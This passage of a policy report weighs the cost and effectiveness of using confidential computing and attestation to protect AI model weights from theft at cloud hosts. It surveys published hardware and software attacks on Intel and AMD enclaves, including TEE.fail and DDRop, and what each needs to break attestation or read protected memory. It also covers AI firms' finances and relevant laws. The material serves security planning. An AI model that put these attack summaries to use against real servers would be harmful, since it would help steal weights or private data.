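### Slower loading

Encryption has its largest effect when a replica starts, because the entire model has to cross the link from the processor to the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured 51.6 GB a second for each unprotected GPU and about 10 GB for each protected one. A 1 TB model spread over eight chips puts 125 GB on each, so loading takes

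125 ÷ 51.6 ≈ 2.4 seconds without protection, and

125 ÷ 10 = 12.5 seconds with it.

Another test in the same paper gives only 3.5 GB a second with protection, which would raise the loading time to 36 seconds. Using more processor threads does not help, because only about one core at a time can encrypt data for each GPU.

How noticeable this delay is depends on where the weights come from. The four fast disks described earlier deliver a combined 25 GB a second and take 40 seconds to read the model. Eight protected GPUs can together accept at least 28 GB a second, so encryption adds almost no time if the server forwards the weights while it reads them. Loading from main memory is at least five times slower with protection. The fastest autoscaling systems copy weights directly from GPUs in other servers, which protected mode blocks. Each chip would need about 42 seconds to receive its share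 at 3 GB a second, compared with 3 seconds at 40 GB a second.

In money, the delay is trivial for a service with a regular daily cycle. If an operator starts 2,000 servers every evening and each takes 10 seconds longer, it loses

2,000 × 10 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 5.6 server-hours

out of the 48,000 that the service in the earlier example uses each day. Sudden bursts are a bigger problem, because customers wait while new replicas load. An operator with protected machines would probably keep more replicas running and start new ones less often. It would pay for more idle time, but the weights would reach fewer different machines. Pooling many models on shared GPUs, as Alibaba does, would suffer more, because weights cross the encrypted link at every switch.

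### Attacks that need access to the machine

In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers repeatedly broke the protection of Intel and AMD processors with cheap devices placed between a server's processor and its memory. These attacks matter even when a model runs on Nvidia GPUs, because the key to the weights normally goes to the protected virtual machine on the processor. Someone who can read that virtual machine's memory may be able to take the key and decrypt the copy of the weights that the host already stores.

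| Demonstration | What it exposed | Physical access needed |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Data protected by Intel's older SGX technology, on servers with DDR4 memory | A device fitted to the memory |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Data protected by Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory | A device fitted to the memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Secrets protected by current Intel and AMD technology, including keys that Intel machines use for attestation | A device fitted to the memory, plus control of the operating system |
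| DDRop (2026) | The private memory of a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, and false attestation reports | One brief visit to fit a device, plus control of the host's software |

The attack equipment costs little. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts it at $50 to $1,000 for Battering RAM and WireTap. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists parts worth $159, not counting labour and research. Fitting the device is also quick. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes an account that describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

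TEE.fail was the first of these attacks to matter for recent AI servers, because it works on DDR5 memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on machines with the older DDR4. The researchers told SecurityWeek that TEE.fail also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on the protected virtual machine. A developer could therefore receive a convincing report that a GPU was protected when it was not.

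DDRop went further because it can change what a protected machine does as well as read from it. On Intel's system, the researchers read a virtual machine's memory and then restored everything, so the victim noticed nothing. They also got their own virtual machine to pass attestation as if it were running trusted software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that reading the memory worked only in Intel's default mode. The false attestation also worked in its stricter mode.

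#### How the makers replied

Intel and AMD do not count physical attacks of this kind as failures of their products. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company has no plans for mitigations, for the same reason. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to a group that included De Meulemeester. Nvidia acknowledged TEE.fail and was reportedly preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

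The makers' published threat models had always excluded physical attacks, but customers could easily have missed this. Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticises exaggerated promises by companies, large and small, that use the technology.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that TEE.fail and Battering RAM both exploit the way current processors encrypt memory, and that fixing this weakness requires a change to the processor itself. A software update would not be enough, so the servers that developers rent today will probably stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

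### Attacks through software alone

Other researchers have broken AMD's protection using only software. *Mior* (2026) shows how a malicious host can read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine, or produce valid attestation reports for it. *SKYFALL* describes a flaw that lets privileged software recover data from protected virtual machines, and AMD has assigned it an official vulnerability number. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers both.

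*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software attack on AMD's older Milan processors that extracts the secret from which a chip derives the keys that sign its attestation reports. A careful developer would stop releasing weights to those processors.

Chip makers do treat software flaws as their responsibility. In August, Intel released firmware updates for several flaws in TDX that it rated as high severity (Intel, 2026). A developer is still exposed until all its hosts have installed such an update, unless it cuts off keys to the hosts that haven't and loses their capacity.

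Attestation also does not show where a machine is. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. They found that an attacker could divert the connection, so that a customer checks a genuine server but sends its data to a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the team tried seven ways of tying attestation to the connection and that none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp.

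A guarded data centre may not help if the developer's key service accepts any genuine chip. A thief could buy a server, break its protection at leisure, and try to have the key sent there. The key service could instead accept only chips that the developer recorded when its hosts installed them. This would make spot capacity harder to use, because the developer would have to know in advance every machine it might use.

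### Why the host's own access matters most

Attestation is meant to guard against the cloud company itself, so the company's own building security does not remove the threat of physical attack. *TEE Anchor* points out that machines in tightly controlled data centres are more resistant to such attacks, but this security protects only against outsiders, such as burglars and foreign agents, who try to get in.

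De Meulemeester and colleagues name three ways an attacker might get the brief physical access that DDRop needs. A technician or contractor could carry out the attack, someone could tamper with the server during delivery, or a government could compel access. The last two matter for developers that rent servers in many countries, because using more countries and operators exposes those servers to more governments and suppliers.

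The protection therefore works much better against some people than others. The table assumes an up-to-date Intel server with Nvidia GPUs and a key service that the host does not control.

| Who wants the weights | How far attestation helps |
|---|---|
| Another customer of the same host | Strong protection, apart from undiscovered flaws |
| An administrator of the host who works remotely | Strong protection, apart from undiscovered flaws |
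| A technician with access to the server but not to its software | Good protection, since the attacks on current servers also need control of the software |
| A technician and an administrator who work together | Weak protection |
| The host company, or a government that can compel it | Weak protection |

Confidential computing still makes theft by the host considerably harder. Without it, a single administrator could read the weights from a desk and might leave no trace. Stealing protected weights requires a person at the server, a device and control of the software, and the more people are involved, the more likely one of them is to talk. If Habryka is right that there is only a small chance of a cloud company deciding to steal Claude's weights, most of the danger at a host comes from individuals, and attestation is good value at a cost of 3 percent. It offers much less to a developer that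 fears a hostile competitor or a leading state.

Such a developer would also have to watch the machines. Inspecting a sample would not be enough, as with altered chips. If one of the 12,500 servers had a device, a random check of 300 would have a 2.4 percent chance of finding it. The developer would need seals or sensors on every server, or cameras over every aisle, and would have to receive the records directly so that the host could not alter them. Anthropic could demand this more easily at the data centres it leases for its own use than at SpaceX's.

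## Whether falling prices leave room to pay for security

Protecting model weights with well-tuned attestation takes about 3 percent more machines. The rapid fall in AI prices does not in itself help developers pay for them, because it reduces what customers pay. Developers have extra money for security only if their own costs fall faster than their prices.

### The price of a given ability and the price of the newest model

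The research group Epoch AI tracks the lowest price of getting a model to reach a given score on a standard test. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the group, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that this price has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, the price after a year is one-thirteenth of what it was. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

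The price of a new ability falls fastest at first, by 66 percent a quarter, and half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of ability may briefly charge a premium, until competition removes it.

Estimates of how fast the price of a given level of performance is falling vary widely. Earlier work by Epoch AI found that it fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the trend at very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In its example from a hard mathematics test, reaching a score of about 27 percent took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and only 5 million that December, but the cost fell by a factor of only three because the newer model cost about three times as much per token. Small distilled models also do unusually well on tests, according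 to the newsletter, so the falls may be partly an artefact of measuring ability that way.

The newest models do not necessarily get cheaper. Tunguz (2026), an investor, finds that the price of Google's models has been tripling each year, while the price of OpenAI's flagship fell and then rose again. Anthropic has kept its prices steady for some time but lowered them for its most powerful models.

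Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 list prices to build a price index of the kind statisticians use for computers. The average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. After adjustment for ability, prices fell by about 40 percent a year, entirely because new models did more for a similar price. That estimate has a wide uncertainty range, from 10 to 59 percent, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task. The halving times for token prices in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) imply yearly falls close to Zhu's.

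| What the estimate follows | Change in a year |
|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given test score (Roodman and Bye) | −92% |
| Tokens from economy models (Du) | −47% |
| Tokens from all models on sale, adjusted for ability (Zhu) | −40% |
| Tokens from mid-priced models (Du) | −36% |
| Average list price of models on sale (Zhu) | +7% |

The first row matters to customers who are content with last year's ability and will switch to whichever model offers it at the lowest price. A frontier developer earns most of its money from new models, so the last row is a better guide to its income per token. But Zhu had only list prices and would have missed any increase in private discounts.

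### Price, cost and margin

Suppose a developer charges $10 for a million tokens and spends $3 on the chips, power and buildings needed to produce them. Its margin, the share of the price left after costs, is 70 percent. In the test where Wang and colleagues found the larger loss, protection required 21.1 percent more machines. That would raise the developer's cost to $3.63 and reduce its margin to 64 percent.

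If better software and chips then cut both the price and the cost to a tenth, the margin with protection would still be 64 percent, because the extra machines would also cost a tenth as much per token. But if competition cut the price to $3.50 while the cost stayed at $3, the same protection would push the cost above the price. Whether a developer can pay for protection therefore depends on why prices are falling.

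If Roodman and Bye are right about the early premium, developers earn their widest margin on a new model in its first months on sale. Its weights are also most worth stealing then, so developers can best afford to protect the models that most need it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and spend

Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports from the prospectus that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic had committed to its capacity in advance, and its revenue grew faster than these costs. The 2025 figures in the table below are calculated from the 1,300 percent revenue growth reported by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

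| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | about $1.2 billion | about $2.3 billion | about 200% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 55% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about $17 billion | nearly $10 billion | about 58% |

The second-quarter figures come from Forlini, and the third-quarter compute bill comes from Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis. The ratio got worse again in the third quarter. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit in the second quarter. Anthropic mainly blamed its expensive short-term computing contracts, which cost $5.0 billion, about half of the compute bill. Mowshowitz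 cites an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, but adjusted figures leave out some real costs, so they are a poor guide to what a company can afford.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that an estimated less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill went on serving customers, and that most of the rest went on research and development. Kahn's figure for the cost of the tokens that Anthropic sold, $2.4 billion or 27 percent of the bill, is consistent with that estimate. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing, which is more than the whole bill and probably includes other expenses.

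OpenAI is much further from a profit. It lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter of 2026, up from $10.1 billion in the second, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Revenue rose by nearly half, to $10 billion, so it lost $1.09 per dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 the quarter before. The loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock compensation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

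OpenAI has not published a compute bill directly comparable to Anthropic's. The closest figures are for 2025, when it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it took in as revenue. A company whose costs exceed its revenue by this much pays for security with its investors' money, whatever happens to token prices.

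### What protection would cost Anthropic

Downing's estimate gives an upper limit on what Anthropic spent on serving in the first half of 2026:

$8.9 billion ÷ 3 ≈ $3.0 billion.

If attestation required 3.1 percent more machines, as in Asad and Grunseid's tuned set-up, it would have added at most

3.1% × $3.0 billion ≈ $0.09 billion,

or 0.6 percent of revenue. With 21.1 percent more machines, it would have added at most

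21.1% × $3.0 billion ≈ $0.63 billion,

or 3.9 percent of revenue. Even the worst result in the benchmarks, 64 percent more machines for a small model on standard software, would have come to about 12 percent.

These sums cover only the serving machines, but the weights are also stored on research machines. Asad and Grunseid found that protected training took up to 13 percent longer. If all of the remaining $5.9 billion was spent on work that slowed by 13 percent, protecting it would have cost another $0.77 billion. A developer with a well-tuned serving fleet could therefore pay several times as much to protect its research as its public service.

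Isolation costs more than attestation. Doubling its serving machines so it could use only two sites would have cost Anthropic up to $3.0 billion more over six months, or 18 percent of revenue, not including special buildings.

A year earlier, needing 21.1 percent more machines would have made Anthropic sell tokens at a loss. Kahn reports that its serving costs have since risen by 135 percent and its revenue by 1,300 percent, so those costs took up nearly nine-tenths of revenue in early 2025. Margins could narrow again, since Anthropic warns investors that it may have to cut its prices. If prices halved and nothing else changed, the $0.63 billion would take 7.7 percent of revenue.

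Anthropic also cannot count on keeping its customers. About 80 percent of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, and many can leave with little or no notice. At the end of June it had about $10.8 billion of sales under contract but not yet delivered, far less than the hundreds of billions it has promised to suppliers. Security spending that looks small against this year's revenue could look large if sales stopped growing while the payments to suppliers continued.

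### A developer that cannot get more machines

The calculation so far assumes that Anthropic can buy the extra machines. In early 2026 it could not buy enough even for its existing customers. When a fleet is full and cannot grow, protection reduces the number of tokens the developer can sell. A 3 percent loss of output would then cost up to

3% × $16.3 billion ≈ $0.49 billion

in six months, and a 17.5 percent loss (the equivalent of needing 21.1 percent more machines) up to $2.85 billion. These are about five times the cost of simply buying machines, because each dollar that Anthropic spent on serving brought in more than five dollars of revenue.

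The developer can usually lose less than this. It can first turn away its least valuable work, such as half-price batch jobs. It can also rent short-term capacity at a higher rate or take machines from research. Replacing the output lost to well-tuned protection would use about 1.6 percent of Anthropic's research computing, and replacing the larger loss would use nearly 11 percent. According to You, Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold each year. If its capacity grew at that rate, it would take about eight days to add the 3.1 percent needed to replace the smaller loss and about 50 days to add the 21.1 percent needed to replace the larger one.

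AI developers seem to be shorter of machines than of money. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion of cash and investments at Anthropic. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing. A developer with more money than machines might pay for guards, sensors and stronger doors, which take no chips away from customers, but resist encryption that slows every server by a sixth.

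### A host with a thin margin

Many companies rent out open-weight models. With little except price and speed to distinguish them, they probably earn much thinner margins than Anthropic does on its own models. Suppose one keeps 10 percent of its revenue after paying for its machines. The most extra machines it can afford is

margin ÷ (1 − margin) = 0.10 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 11 percent.

For Anthropic's serving business, before research and other expenses, the same formula gives more than 400 percent.

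| Cost of protection for each $100 of revenue | 3.1% more machines, or 3% less output | 21.1% more machines, or 17.5% less output |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, if it can buy machines at its usual price | $0.60 | $3.90 |
| Anthropic, if it cannot get machines and loses the sales | $3.00 | $17.50 |
| Host with a 10% margin | $2.80 | $19.00 |

The host would give up more than a quarter of its profit with good tuning and lose money on every sale with poor tuning. It also has no secret weights to protect, so it would buy attestation only if customers paid extra to keep their data private.

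The thin margin matters more to a developer that keeps its weights secret but sells a cheap model in competition with hosts of open-weight models, because it has to match their prices while also paying for protection they do not need. Developers that keep their largest model for internal use and sell smaller ones could face this problem, since open-weight models compete most closely with the smaller ones.

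### Reasons to pay and reasons to hold back

A developer gains from security when it avoids losses of its own. Suppose well-tuned attestation costs Anthropic $0.18 billion a year, twice the half-year figure, and lowers the chance of theft from 6 percent to 3 percent a year. These chances are only illustrative. The protection pays for itself if a theft would cost the company more than

$0.18 billion ÷ 0.03 = $6 billion.

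That is more than a third of its revenue in the first half of 2026. A competitor that openly sold a stolen model might take that much business, but it would also be easy to sue. An intelligence service that used the model for hacking might not take any customers. Shareholders could still lose more than $6 billion if news of the theft lowered the company's value. With the more expensive protection, the threshold rises to about $42 billion.

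Nevo expects market forces to provide too little security, partly because much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company. In principle, Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation helps, because it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so the victims of a theft could not. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety.

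Business customers put some pressure on developers because they can leave quickly after a scandal, but they have more reason to worry about their own data than about the weights. A developer could add the 0.6 percent to its prices, and few customers would notice. Insurers could reward protection with lower premiums, but with so few known thefts, they have little experience to use in setting a price.

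Weights also lose value quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a thief's advantage lasts roughly half a year, until anyone can download a similar model. A developer can reasonably spend the most on protecting its newest model and relax protection of older ones.

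The argument is weaker for buildings and chip designs, which protect successive models for years. Half a year could also matter a great deal if, for instance, software makers needed that time to repair the flaws that a new model can find. The gap may widen if developers hold back their best models, as Anthropic has begun to do, because competitors cannot then learn from those models' answers. The weights may therefore keep their value for longer.

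### What the law requires

Laws can make developers take into account some of the harm to others. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders and outsiders. Developers choose the security measures themselves, and the theft of weights is a reportable critical incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, about 1 percent of what well-tuned attestation would have cost Anthropic in six months. Because developers must do what they publish, they also have a reason to promise little, as Habryka's dispute with Anthropic showed.

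The European Union's AI Act goes further. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure, including rented data centres. The duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later. A fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would exceed the cost of well-tuned attestation but not the cost of slower attestation. The Act's effect depends largely on what the Commission accepts as adequate. Neither the European nor the Californian law sets a Security Level or limits the number of machines and operators that may hold the weights.

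Trade secret law gives developers an older incentive to protect their weights. In the United States, a company can sue over a stolen trade secret only if it took reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer that spread its weights carelessly among many hosts could lose the right to sue, though ordinary encryption and contracts would probably be enough to preserve it. The law is of little use against a foreign intelligence service.

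Two more state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois will be the first US state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). If an audit covers hosts as well as the developer's own systems, the auditor could check how the developer protects its weights at particular hosts without publishing the details.
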